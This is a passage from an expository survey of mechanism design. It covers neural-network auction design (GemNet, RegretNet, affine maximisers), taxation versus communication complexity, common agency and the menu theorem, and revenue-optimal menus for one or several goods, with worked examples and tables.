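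Real values usually fall between grid points, so GemNet also requires a safety margin. Suppose the grid points are 0.02 apart, and between them the price of the lamp changes no faster than the rival's report. Every value is then within 0.01 of a grid point, so moving from the grid point to the true values changes a bidder's own value by at most 0.01 and the price by at most 0.01. Its gain from buying therefore changes by at most 0.02. If at the grid point Anna would lose at least 0.02 by buying, she never gains by buying at any values within 0.01 of it. A finer grid needs a smaller margin, which distorts the prices less, but it has more points to check.

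Jiang and colleagues report the revenue from such auctions when each bidder's value for each good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For comparison, the table also lists the revenue from selling each good in its own second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.50.

| Setting | Separate auctions | GemNet | RegretNet | Upper bound for truthful auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 goods | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
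| 3 bidders, 2 goods | 1.063 | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 |

GemNet's revenue is within 1.8% of the bound with two bidders and within 3.7% with three. With two bidders, RegretNet earns more than the bound, so no truthful auction can match its revenue, even though Jiang and colleagues report an average violation of only 0.001. With three bidders, RegretNet earns less than the bound, so the comparison doesn't show whether a truthful auction could earn as much.

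The upper bound comes from adding up truth-telling conditions, as an example with one buyer shows. Suppose Peter values an item at 4 or 9, with equal probability. Let x₄ and x₉ be his chances of getting it and p₄ and p₉ his payments. The high type won't claim to be the low one if 9x₉ − p₉ ≥ 9x₄ − p₄, and the low type will take part if 4x₄ − p₄ ≥ 0. These conditions make both ½(9x₉ − p₉ − 9x₄ + p₄) and 4x₄ − p₄ nonnegative, so adding them to the expected revenue, ½p₄ + ½p₉, gives an upper bound on that revenue. The payments cancel in the sum, leaving 4.5x₉ − 0.5x₄, which is at most 4.5. No truthful sale can earn more than 4.50 on average, and a price of 9 earns that amount.

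With several bidders, the calculation needs a multiplier for each bidder, each pair of that bidder's types, and each combination of the others' reports. Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to choose these multipliers and design it so that the payments always cancel. Any multipliers with this property give a valid bound, so a badly trained network only makes the bound looser. They compute the bound on a grid and then prove that a corrected version holds for all values in between. With two bidders and two goods, their grid has 50 values per good, while exact linear programming was feasible only up to 10.

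### Successors and their limits

GemNet's grid is also its main limitation. *BundleFlow* (2025), by the same researchers, learns menus for a single buyer who may value goods more or less together than apart. It discusses extending the method to several buyers and identifies the price adjustment as the main obstacle. With 10 goods there are 1,023 bundles, so each buyer's type is a list of 1,023 values, and even a grid with two points for each value would be impossibly large.

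Agents' menus don't have to fit together when the seller has enough units for everybody, as with digital goods, because any combination of choices is then feasible. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization*, where a network computes a price for every possible outcome instead of producing a finite list of options. They suggest approximating scarcity by giving the seller a cost for allocating too much.

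Affine maximisers need no price adjustment because they choose only among complete, feasible allocations. Curry and colleagues train the weights, the constants and the allocations, which may be lotteries. One auction trained with 2,048 possible allocations used only ten of them on simulated bids. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2023) have a network compute all these parameters from descriptions of the bidders and goods, which helps with larger auctions. Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* replaces the list of allocations with a function that assigns a constant to every possible allocation. With two bidders and two goods, this produced a truthful auction with lotteries that earns 2.4% more than the best known truthful auctions without lotteries. It also raised revenue in auctions with up to 10 buyers or 30 goods. Affine maximisers can't represent every truthful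 mechanism, so training may miss the best one no matter how long it runs.

This restriction reduces revenue most when bidders' values are correlated, because one bidder's report then helps predict what another would pay. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) gives an example in which one bidder's value is negligible but informative. Suppose Anna values a lamp at nothing when Peter's value is likely to be high, and at one cent when it is likely to be low. Erika, the seller, should charge Peter 9 euros if Anna reports zero and 4 euros if she reports a cent. If the lamp is worth 6 euros to Peter, he loses when Anna bids nothing and wins when she bids a cent. An earlier network can't represent this sale because it gives each bidder a priority that depends only on their own bid, so a higher bid from Anna never helps Peter win.

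Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, keep the affine maximiser's allocation and add a payment that depends only on the other bidders' values, so it doesn't affect anybody's choice from the menu. In their example, two bidders want one item, and their values always add up to 1. If Anna reports 0.30, Peter's value must be 0.70. A second-price auction sells him the item for 0.30, and Erika, the seller, can add a fee of 0.40 that he owes whether he wins or not. Such fees raise her average revenue from 0.25 to 0.75, the winner's full value on average. But if Peter's value were only 0.60, he would do better to stay away, so the fee relies on the correlation being exactly as Erika believes.

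Learned menus can also work without payments. *MenuNet* (2026) assigns students to schools. A network computes each student's menu, which gives a probability for each school, from the other students' preferences and data about the schools. The mechanism then places the student according to her own ranking, so it is strategy-proof for students. Training reduces both envy between students and the number of wasted places.

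### The number of bits in a menu

When there are many goods, bidders may be unable to state their full valuations, which contain a value for each bundle. Computer scientists therefore study a mechanism's communication complexity, the number of bits the participants must exchange for it to find the allocation and payments. Dobzinski compares this with what he calls taxation complexity, the number of bits needed to specify which of its possible menus an agent faces. In a second-price auction with two bidders, if bids are whole numbers of euros from 0 to 1,023, each bidder has 1,024 possible menus, so the taxation complexity is 10. Taxation complexity depends on the number of possible menus, not on how long each one is or how hard it is to find the best option.

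Dobzinski proves that the taxation complexity of a truthful mechanism is at most its communication complexity when bidders may have any valuation in which more goods are never worth less. The same holds for subadditive valuations, in which two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In these settings, a mechanism with many possible menus therefore requires a lot of communication.

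The result fails for gross substitutes. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism with two bidders, each bidder's valuation determines every price on the other's menu, so there are as many menus as valuations. There are so many gross-substitutes valuations that specifying one takes exponentially many bits in the number of goods. Yet the bidders can find the best allocation with far fewer bits, because they can find the best bundle on a menu without learning the whole menu. Dobzinski explains that this method works only for this class. If bidders could have other valuations, they would have more ways to deviate, and the protocol would no longer be truthful.

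With two bidders, each bidder's menu depends only on the other's valuation, so each can tell the other which menu the other faces. Each then announces its best bundle. This takes twice the taxation complexity plus two bits per good, as well as the communication needed to break ties, which can be large.

With three or more bidders, no single bidder knows another's menu, because it depends on the valuations of several bidders. Dobzinski gives a protocol that lets the others work out a bidder's menu together. The communication this takes grows at most polynomially in the taxation complexity, the number of goods, the number of bidders and the number of bits the others need to find the price of one bundle.

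### What truthfulness costs

An auctioneer who wants a high total value must deal with bidders who may lie and valuations that may be too long to communicate. Either problem can be overcome alone. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is truthful and finds the best allocation, but for subadditive and many other valuations it needs exponentially many bits. If bidders follow instructions, a protocol with polynomially many bits can guarantee half of the highest possible total value for subadditive bidders, which is the best guarantee such a protocol can achieve. Adding Vickrey–Clarke–Groves prices to this protocol doesn't make it truthful, because the proof that the menus fit together requires an allocation with exactly the maximum total value.

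Ron and colleagues report that the best deterministic truthful mechanisms known in 2024 using polynomially many bits guarantee only a fraction of the optimal welfare, and this fraction shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of goods. Randomised mechanisms do much better for subadditive bidders, with a guarantee that falls extremely slowly as the number of goods grows. Researchers had long suspected that truthfulness itself weakens the guarantee of deterministic mechanisms, but had trouble proving it.

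Dobzinski showed how to turn any two-bidder truthful mechanism with little communication into a protocol in which both bidders send one message simultaneously, because each bidder's valuation determines its rival's menu. So if simultaneous messages aren't enough to reach some guarantee, truthful mechanisms aren't either. In 2020, Sepehr Assadi and colleagues used this to find the first gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary protocols. In their setting, each of two bidders has several possible uses for the goods, each use gives every good its own value, and the bidder chooses the best use for the bundle it gets. With polynomially many bits, ordinary protocols can guarantee 3/4 of the highest total value, but truthful mechanisms can guarantee at most 3/4 − 1/240.

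This method works only for two bidders. With three bidders of the same kind, ordinary protocols can't reach 3/4 − 1/240 either, so the limit on truthful mechanisms doesn't establish a gap between truthful and ordinary protocols. Ron and colleagues proved the first gap for more than two bidders by studying the menu directly. Each of their three bidders is either subadditive or single-minded. A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle and has no use for anything less. Ordinary protocols can guarantee half of the highest total value, but any deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees more than about 0.366 of that value needs exponentially many bits.

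The number comes from the price of a single bundle. Suppose a single-minded bidder wants bundle S, and the two subadditive bidders could get a total value of 100 from all the goods. The single-minded bidder's menu lists S at a price p that depends only on the other two bidders.

If S is worth slightly more than p to him, he buys it. The goods outside S may be worthless to the other two, so the auction produces a value of about p when 100 was possible. If S is worth slightly less than p, he buys nothing. The other two might have got 100 from the goods outside S alone, so the best total would have been 100 + p. But with polynomially many bits, the auction can't guarantee more than 50 from two subadditive bidders.

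| Price of S | Share of the best total if he buys | Share if he doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 42% |
| 36.6 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |

The best price makes the two shares equal, which gives (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. An auctioneer who knew whether the goods outside S were valuable to the others could do better by setting a high price if they are and a low one if not. Most of the proof constructs valuations for which the bidders must exchange exponentially many bits to find this out for every possible S.

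A protocol that doesn't have to be truthful avoids the problem because it needn't set a price for S without using the single-minded bidder's report. With only two bidders from this class, truthful mechanisms can match ordinary protocols. A second-price auction for all the goods as one bundle is truthful, needs little communication and guarantees half of the highest total value, which is the most an ordinary protocol can guarantee. Ron and colleagues left open whether any deterministic truthful mechanism using polynomially many bits can substantially improve on the square-root guarantee.

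## Do menus still suffice when several principals compete for the same agent?

The taxation principle assumes a single designer. In common agency, several designers, called principals, offer contracts to the same agent at the same time, as when firms sell to the same customer or lobbies court the same politician. Each principal controls only her own decision and can't make it depend directly on the others' contracts. The agent sees all the offers before dealing with any of the principals. The revelation principle fails in this setting, but menus still suffice, because any equilibrium outcome that principals can reach with more complicated mechanisms is also an equilibrium outcome when they offer menus.

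### What the agent knows besides its type

Suppose Erika sells a piano and Anna sells a matching stool. The piano is worth 500 euros to Peter, and the stool is worth another 100 if he has the piano and nothing otherwise. These two numbers are his type. He would pay Erika up to 540 euros for the piano if Anna charges 60 for the stool, but only 510 if she charges 90. If Erika posts a price of 520, Peter buys the piano when the stool costs 60 but not when it costs 90, although his type is the same. A direct mechanism in which he reported only his type would have to treat him alike in both cases.

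This would not matter if Anna's offer were fixed, because Erika could include it when calculating what the piano is worth to each type, and the revelation principle would apply to her problem. But Anna chooses her offer too, and whether she gains by changing it depends on how Peter would then deal with Erika. An equilibrium in common agency must therefore specify the agent's best choice for every possible set of offers, including offers nobody expects.

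### An option that nobody takes

*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which an option that the agent never chooses is essential. The principals, Erika and Anna, each decide on A, B or C. The agent, Peter, has only one possible type, so he has no private information. The table lists the payoffs of Erika, Anna and Peter, in that order.

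| Erika's decision | Anna: A | Anna: B | Anna: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each principal offers Peter a choice between B and C. He takes B from both, since any other pair on these menus gives him 0, and everyone gets 1. Anna would get 2 if Peter took A from her and B from Erika. But if her menu includes A, Peter takes it together with C from Erika, which gives him 10 and Anna −1. Menus without A give Anna at most 1, so she can't gain by changing her offer. The game is symmetric, so Erika can't either.

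With only one possible type, a direct mechanism is a single fixed offer. If Erika offered only B, Anna would offer only A and get 2, so direct mechanisms cannot produce the outcome in which both choose B. C and C is the only pair of fixed offers from which neither principal would want to switch, and it gives everyone 0.

These menus deter Anna only if she can't offer lotteries. If she offered a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of B, Peter would expect 1.1 from taking B from Erika and 1.0 from taking C. He would take B, and Anna would get 1.1. The menus still deter her when she can offer lotteries if we change Peter's payoff from 0 to 1 when one principal chooses B and the other C. He is then indifferent between Erika's two options when Anna offers B, so any chance of A makes him take C from Erika. Anna could prevent this only by making her own C at least eight times as likely as A, and she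 would then lose more than she gains.

Martimort and Stole give two other reasons why the revelation principle fails. First, a principal may want the agent to lie to her rival, so an equilibrium with honest reports may not exist. Second, the agent can coordinate the principals' decisions by randomising. Pavan and Calzolari (2010), in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games*, give an example where one principal chooses t or b and the other l or r. The agent gets 1 from every pair except b with r, which gives him 0. In one equilibrium, each principal offers both of her options, and the agent picks each of the three pairs that give him 1 a third of the time. If the principals instead drew their decisions independently with the same frequencies, they would produce b with r one time in nine.

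Pavan and Calzolari doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because a principal can usually break the agent's indifference. In their example, the principal who chooses t or b gets a payoff of 2 from the pair (t, l) and 1 from every other pair, so she averages 4/3 in this equilibrium. If she offered only an even lottery between t and b, the agent would strictly prefer l, and she would average 3/2.

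### The menu theorem

Peters (2001), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole independently proved that principals need no mechanism more complicated than a menu. Economists call this result the menu theorem or the delegation principle.

Martimort and Stole assume one agent with finitely many possible types, and principals who each have finitely many decisions. Each principal can use any mechanism that turns the agent's messages into decisions or lotteries over decisions, and the principals and the agent may all randomise. For every equilibrium of this game, the game with menus has an equilibrium that gives each type the same probabilities of each combination of decisions. If a principal has a limited number of messages in the original game, her menus can have at most that many options.

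The proof starts with the construction used for the taxation principle. Each principal replaces her mechanism with a menu of every decision or lottery that some message would have produced under it. The agent can then choose exactly the combinations he could previously reach by sending messages, so the combination he chose before is still optimal for him.

Suppose a principal chooses at random between two forms that offer the same options, one in English and one in French, and an indifferent agent picks a different option depending on the language. If the principal offers a single menu of those options instead, the agent can no longer use the language to decide, but he can randomise between the options himself in the same proportions.

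The last step is to check that no principal wants to switch to another menu. For any such menu, she could have offered, in the original game, a mechanism whose possible results are exactly the items on that menu. We define the agent's strategy so that he responds to the new menu as he would have responded to that mechanism. A switch that made her better off in the menu game would then have made her better off in the original game too, which contradicts the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium.

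Pavan and Calzolari also state a converse of the theorem for games in which principals can offer every menu and possibly more complicated mechanisms. Such a game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the game with menus alone. They require each mechanism's set of results to be compact, which ensures that the agent has a best option if his utility is continuous. To prove the converse, we let the agent treat any more complicated mechanism as the menu of its results. A principal who can't gain by offering that menu then can't gain by offering the mechanism either.

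This argument depends on a particular response from the agent when he is indifferent, and a different response might make the complicated mechanism profitable. Peters therefore calls the equilibria with menus weakly robust in his 1999 working paper of the same title.

Under the menu theorem, unlike the taxation principle, a principal cannot always drop the options that no type takes. Removing C from the menus in the example would destroy the equilibrium. An equilibrium menu can therefore have more options than the agent has types, as *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) points out. The theorem assumes that the principals have no private information, and it can fail if they do.

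### Competing price schedules

Suppose two firms sell different products to the same customer, and each can offer any quantity at any price. By the menu theorem, each firm can offer a list of quantities and prices. As with a single seller, only the lowest price for each quantity matters, so Martimort and Stole reduce the list to a price schedule P(q). In 2003 Frank Page and Paulo Monteiro proved a corresponding principle for competition in nonlinear prices, using catalogues of products and prices instead of menus.

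One firm's best schedule depends on the other's through the customer's indirect utility,

Û(q₁, p₁, θ) = max over q₂ of U(q₁, p₁, q₂, P₂(q₂), θ).

Û is the highest utility a customer of type θ can get after buying q₁ from the first firm for p₁, if he then makes the best purchase from the second. We used the same calculation to find that Peter would pay 540 euros for the piano when the stool costs 60. The first firm can treat Û as the customer's utility and solve an ordinary single-seller problem. But Û can depend on the second firm's prices for quantities that nobody buys in equilibrium, so we can't leave these prices out.

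Economists still model competition by having firms offer menus. In *Screening Under Competition* (2026), each firm posts a compact set of contracts that includes the option of no trade and no payment, and an indifferent customer chooses the contract that pays the firm most.

The menu theorem does not identify which menus principals will offer. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) develops a method for finding them when each principal cares only about her own outcome and the agent's type. Feng calculates the agent's indirect utility for each principal, solves that principal's problem as if she were alone, and then looks for mechanisms that are best replies to one another.

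Ties can prevent these separate solutions from forming an equilibrium. Suppose Erika and Anna each have an old piano to give away or sell, and Peter wants only one, which is worth 600 euros to him. If Anna asks 300, Erika's best price is also 300, provided Peter buys from her when he is indifferent. The same is true for Anna if Erika asks 300. But Peter can't favour both of them, so these prices are not an equilibrium. With one principal, economists usually assume the agent breaks ties in her favour. Feng therefore adds a condition under which the agent can break ties in a way that suits all the principals at once. This condition holds if the agent is never indifferent between different combinations of outcomes, or if all principals but one make a single offer.

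If the agent is never indifferent, Feng's method finds exactly the equilibria in which every option on every menu is chosen by some type. It misses equilibria that depend on options no type chooses, such as C. Feng calls these options strategic shields.

He applies the method to an agent who wants the sum of two principals' decisions to match his type. In one kind of equilibrium, one principal offers a short list of distinct choices, and the other lets the agent choose freely within each. A franchiser, for example, might allow only a few store formats while local partners let each shop adjust its products and prices. In another application, one firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a base product, and its rival sells a menu of upgrades.

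### Reporting what the rivals offer

The revelation principle can be restored by asking the agent for more than his type. Asking him to describe the other principals' mechanisms as well, however, leads to an infinite regress. Suppose Erika promises to match any lower price that Anna charges, and Anna's price depends on what Erika has promised. To describe Anna's rule to Erika, Peter, the agent, has to describe how it responds to Erika's rule, which responds to Anna's, and so on.

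Epstein and Peters solved this problem in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms* (1999) by constructing a universal set of mechanisms that can represent every specific set. They enlarge the agents' language step by step and prove that it converges to one that can describe all mechanisms, including those that use the language itself. Honest reports in this language are enough to reproduce equilibrium outcomes. They allow several agents, but each agent deals with only one principal, and they consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

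The universal language is so complicated that economists rarely use it in applications. Pavan and Calzolari propose a simpler report for a single agent, who states his type and the contracts he is choosing with the other principals. He does not have to describe their mechanisms, so there is no regress. In the example with A, B and C, Erika would choose C if Peter reported that he was taking A from Anna, and B otherwise. Peter has no reason to lie, because he prefers Erika's C when he takes Anna's A and Erika's B when he takes Anna's B.

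Pavan and Calzolari prove that these reports can reproduce every outcome of a menu equilibrium in which the agent's strategy is Markov and nobody randomises over menus or choices, though the principals may offer lotteries. The agent's strategy is Markov if his choice from one principal's menu depends only on his type and the contracts he chooses elsewhere, not on options he has turned down. Conversely, every equilibrium outcome of the game with these reports is also an equilibrium outcome with unrestricted menus.

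The restriction to Markov strategies excludes no outcomes if the agent always has a single best option, but it may exclude some if he can be indifferent. In one of Pavan and Calzolari's examples, three principals deal with an agent whose type everyone knows. If the second principal offers only r or the third offers only d, the agent ends up with both r and d and is then indifferent between m and b from the first principal. The table gives the payoffs of the two principals who might deviate.

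| Outcome | Second principal | Third principal |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4 | 4 |
| m, with r and d | 0 | 5 |
| b, with r and d | 5 | 0 |

The agent deters both principals by choosing m when the second has deviated and b when the third has. If his choice could depend only on the contracts r and d, it would be the same in both cases, and one of the two principals would gain by deviating. Pavan and Calzolari solve this by also asking the agent which principal has deviated. If the agent or the principals randomise, the first principal has to respond to a report with a set of contracts that are equally good for the agent, and let him choose among them.

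When the agent's type is known, Markov strategies are enough if, among the choices from a principal's menu that are best for the agent, a single one is worst for every other principal. This always holds with two principals, since there is only one other. When the type is private, Pavan and Calzolari also assume that an agent who takes his equilibrium contracts from all the other principals also takes his equilibrium contract from the remaining principal, if she hasn't changed her menu.

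Their reports are especially simple in a market with two sellers. Suppose a buyer of type θ who buys q₁ and q₂ units values them at

θ(q₁ + q₂) + λq₁q₂,

where λ measures how much the goods complement each other. Each unit from the first seller is then worth m = θ + λq₂ to him. If λ is 0.5, a buyer of type 10 who takes 4 units from the second seller values each of the first seller's units at 12, and so does a buyer of type 11 who takes 2. The first seller can give both the same contract, so the buyer only has to report m. His report is honest if the quantity never falls as m rises and the payment follows the one-good price formula, with m in place of the buyer's value. This holds for schedules under which m rises with the type. Pavan and Calzolari use the method to show that, in the equilibria they study, the sellers can't sustain the quantities that would maximise their joint profit.

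### When single offers are enough

In many models of common agency, principals make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Pavan and Calzolari report two results that justify this. Peters proved in 2003 that such offers can produce every outcome of an equilibrium without randomisation if no principal's payoff depends on the other principals' decisions, and the agent's ranking of each principal's decisions depends neither on his type nor on what the others decide. If the agent also acts himself, for example by exerting effort, this ranking may vary only with differences in his action that the contracts can distinguish.

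Andrea Attar and co-authors proved in 2008 that mechanisms in which the agent reports only his type are sufficient, even when principals' payoffs depend on one another and players randomise. They assume one agent, finitely many decisions and contracts without lotteries. They also assume that the agent is never indifferent and that his ranking of one principal's decisions does not depend on the other principals' decisions or his own action. If his type is known, such a mechanism is a single offer.

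In the example with A, B and C, Peter prefers Erika's B to her C if Anna chooses B, but prefers C if Anna chooses A, so neither result applies. They don't apply to the piano and the stool either, since Peter values the stool only if he has the piano.

Another example from Martimort and Stole has the required separation. Two wholesalers supply the same retailer, who alone knows whether demand is high or low. Each wholesaler can take a high or a low action, and the retailer wants both actions to match demand. A wholesaler gains when her own action matches demand and loses when her rival's does. Neither wholesaler's offer affects the retailer's choice from the other's menu. Martimort and Stole show that each therefore offers both actions, whatever mechanisms are available. Each could get the same result by asking the retailer about demand and acting on the answer.

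### Several agents who watch the principals

With several agents, a principal's response to one agent can depend on what the others tell her. Suppose two sellers, Erika and Anna, have plenty of lamps, which cost them nothing, and each of three buyers would pay up to 10 euros for one. If both sellers post a price of 9 euros and share the buyers equally, each earns 13.50 euros on average. Anna does better by cutting her price to 8 euros, since she then sells to all three buyers and earns 24 euros.

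Now suppose Erika promises to charge 9 unless at least two buyers report that Anna has changed her offer, in which case Erika will give lamps away. Anna makes the same promise about Erika. If Anna cuts her price to 8, the buyers report it, and she sells nothing. If she hasn't changed her offer, one buyer who falsely reports a change can't lower Erika's price, so no buyer gains by lying alone. The sellers can therefore keep the price at 9. This wouldn't work with a single buyer, because he would always report a change and get his lamp for free.

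Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, generalised this idea. Each agent reports his type and recommends a rule for the principal to follow, where a rule maps the agents' types to decisions. The principal follows a rule if all the agents, or all but one, recommend it, and otherwise takes a fixed decision. With at least three agents, no single agent can stop the principal from following a rule that all the others recommend. If a principal deviates, the agents can punish her by recommending to her rivals a rule that harms her. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) describes these recommendation mechanisms as an extension of menus, since with only one agent, recommending a decision is the same as choosing from a menu.

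Yamashita's theorem applies when there are three or more agents, mechanisms do not use lotteries, and nobody randomises in equilibrium. For each principal there is a threshold payoff, and an allocation is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least her threshold. Economists call such results folk theorems. In *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, Peters and Troncoso Valverde show how to support random and correlated outcomes too, and find that competing principals can support at least as many outcomes as a single designer could.

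The theorem therefore rules out little, and some of the outcomes it allows are collusive, as in the lamp market. These outcomes depend on how the agents coordinate. If all three buyers falsely reported that Anna had changed her offer, they would get free lamps, and no buyer could change the result by being the only one to tell the truth. Pavan and Calzolari conclude that economists need to restrict the mechanisms or the agents' behaviour for the theory to make useful predictions.

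### Telling agents different things

In the models of Yamashita and of Epstein and Peters, all agents see the same mechanisms. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) lets a principal privately tell each agent something about how she will respond to the agents' messages. These private disclosures can undermine equilibria in which agents punish her.

In their first example, Erika tries to keep Anna's payoff low, and three agents advise her. Demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only two of the agents know which it is. Erika and Anna each choose low or high. Anna gets 5 if Erika's choice matches demand and 6 if it doesn't, while Erika gets the negative of Anna's payoff. The table gives each agent's payoff.

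| | Anna matches demand | Anna doesn't match demand |
|---|---|---|
| Erika matches demand | 8 | 1 |
| Erika doesn't match demand | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If Anna can't tell the agents different things, they can help Erika keep Anna's payoff at 5. But suppose Anna chooses at random and tells only one of the informed agents what she chose. When her choice doesn't match demand, this agent, like Anna, wants Erika's choice not to match demand either. To keep Anna's payoff at 5, Erika would therefore have to ignore him and, since the uninformed agent can't help, rely on the other informed agent alone.

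Anna can make this agent unreliable too, by choosing low slightly more often than high. For example, she can choose low 60% of the time. When demand is low, he then expects 5.2 if Erika chooses low and 4.5 if she chooses high. When demand is high, he expects 4.5 if Erika chooses low and 3.8 if she chooses high, so he wants her to choose low whatever demand is. Attar and colleagues prove that Anna can guarantee herself at least 5 + 1/6, whatever mechanism Erika uses.

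Private disclosures can also create new equilibrium outcomes. In another example, two principals want to coordinate their decisions with each other and with a state that only one of two agents knows. One principal sends each agent the number 1 or 2. She takes one decision if the numbers match, which happens two thirds of the time, and another if they don't. Each number alone reveals nothing about her decision, but the agents report both numbers to the other principal, who can then work out what she will do.

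The informed agent must not learn the decision himself. In one of the two states, an honest report gives him 3 under the first decision and 7.5 under the second, while a false report gives him 5 and 3.5. Since the first decision has a probability of two thirds, he expects 4.5 either way and has no reason to lie. If he knew the first decision would be made, he would lie and get 5 instead of 3. Attar and colleagues prove that the principals can't reach their highest payoff in this example without private disclosures, even with the universal mechanisms of Epstein and Peters.

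They also give a new revelation principle for games with at least two principals and two agents. If the numbers of types and decisions are finite, the agents take no actions of their own, and everyone may randomise, then any equilibrium outcome is also the outcome of an equilibrium in which each agent honestly tells each principal his type and the private signals he received from the other principals. The principals don't need to randomise over their mechanisms in this equilibrium, because they can use the signals to produce the same correlations. Further rounds of communication do not change the set of equilibrium outcomes, provided the agents' strategies satisfy a technical limit on complexity.

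With a single agent, a principal has nobody to keep a disclosure secret from. The menu theorem applies to principals who show their whole menus at once, but Attar and colleagues note that principals who reveal their menus gradually can still support some additional outcomes.

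## How is the best menu found, and how long must it be?

A seller who deals with one buyer at a time and has no rivals can offer any menu she likes. To find the one that earns the most, she can search among indirect utility functions instead of price lists. In a truthful mechanism, a buyer of type θ pays θ·∇U(θ) − U(θ), where ∇U(θ) lists the slopes of U at θ and therefore the goods he gets. If the goods cost the seller nothing, her average revenue is

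R(U) = E[θ·∇U(θ) − U(θ)],

where E is the average over all types, weighted by how common they are. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2014), in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, state her problem as maximising R over all convex functions U that are never negative and have slopes between 0 and 1. These are the conditions for truthfulness, for participation and for slopes that are chances of getting a good.

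### One good

Suppose the buyer's value v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Integrating by parts gives

R(U) = ∫₀¹ (v·U′(v) − U(v)) dv = U(1) − 2∫₀¹ U(v) dv.

Since U(v) is U(0) plus the area under the allocation rule y up to v, the same revenue is

R = ∫₀¹ (2v − 1)·y(v) dv − U(0).

The factor 2v − 1 is negative below ½ and positive above it. The seller should therefore set U(0) to zero, give nothing to buyers with values below ½ and sell for certain to everybody else. This is the same as posting a price of ½, which half the buyers accept, so the expected revenue is ¼.

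Economists call 2v − 1, or v − (1 − v), the buyer's virtual value. If the seller gives buyers with value v a slightly better chance of the good, she can charge them v for each unit of extra chance, but buyers with higher values, who make up a share 1 − v of all buyers, then all gain the same amount of utility.

With one good, lotteries never help the seller. Erika's menu with an even chance of the piano for 250 euros gave the same results as a coin toss between prices of 500 and 700. Its revenue is therefore the average of what those two prices earn, so the better of the two earns at least as much as the menu. Any menu for one good is equivalent to a random posted price. Rochet credits John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser with proving in 1983 that a posted price is optimal whatever the distribution of values.

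### Two goods

Now let the seller have a lamp and a vase, whose values θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sold separately at ½ each, they earn 0.5. Integrating by parts again gives

R(U) = ∫₀¹ U(1, t) dt + ∫₀¹ U(t, 1) dt − 3∫∫ U(θ₁, θ₂) dθ₁dθ₂.

Revenue rises with the utility of buyers who value one of the goods at its maximum and falls by three times the average utility.

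Suppose she charges p for either good alone and b for both, and write s = b − p for the extra price of the second good. If she lowers the lamp's price by a small amount ε, U rises by ε for the buyers who take only the lamp. They have θ₁ > p and θ₂ < s, so they make up a share s(1 − p) of all buyers. The change in the first integral raises her revenue by εs, and the change in the last term lowers it by 3εs(1 − p). At the best price these changes cancel, so 1 − p = ⅓ and p = ⅔.

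If she lowers b by ε instead, U rises by ε for the buyers who take both goods. Their share is A = (1 − s)² − ½(p − s)², and the two edge integrals each rise by ε(1 − s). The condition is now 2(1 − s) = 3A. With p = ⅔, this gives s = (2 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.195, so the price b of the two goods together is (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862.

| Menu | Share who buy something | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each good for 0.5 | 75% | 0.500 |
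| Only the pair, for 0.816 | 67% | 0.544 |
| Each good for 0.667, both for 0.862 | 67% | 0.549 |

The best price for a single good is higher than the ½ the seller would charge if she sold only that good, because a lower price would also lead some buyers to buy that good alone instead of both.

These calculations show only that the prices are the best for a menu of this shape. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved in 2006 that no menu does better, even with lotteries, for two or three goods of this kind. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias reached the same conclusion for up to six goods by a method that is easiest to follow with one good. Take any function z that rises from z(0) = 0 to z(1) = 1 with a slope of at most 2 and is never negative. Then

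R(U) = U(1) − 2∫U ≤ z(1)U(1) − ∫z′U = ∫zU′ ≤ ∫z,

so the area under z is an upper bound on the revenue of every menu. If z stays at zero until ½ and then rises with slope 2, the area is ¼, so no menu can beat the posted price of ½. With m goods there is one such function for each good, rising from 0 to 1 as that good's value rises, and the slopes may add up to at most m + 1.

Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias call the optimal menu the Straight-Jacket Auction. It sets a price for each number of goods so that, among buyers who value only r of the m goods, a share r/(m + 1) buys something. With three goods, a quarter of the buyers who value only one good should buy, so the price of a single good is 0.75. Two goods cost 1.146 and all three cost 1.226, so the third good adds only 0.08. They conjecture that this menu is optimal for any number of goods.

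### Why several goods are hard

With one good, the seller can use the virtual value to decide separately what each type should get. With several, the chances of getting the lamp and the vase are slopes of the same utility function, so she can't choose them independently. Rochet and Choné point out that a type's utility is the sum of the slopes along any path from a type with no utility. Each path suggests a different way of dividing among the types the revenue she gives up to keep buyers truthful, so there is no single formula for the virtual value.

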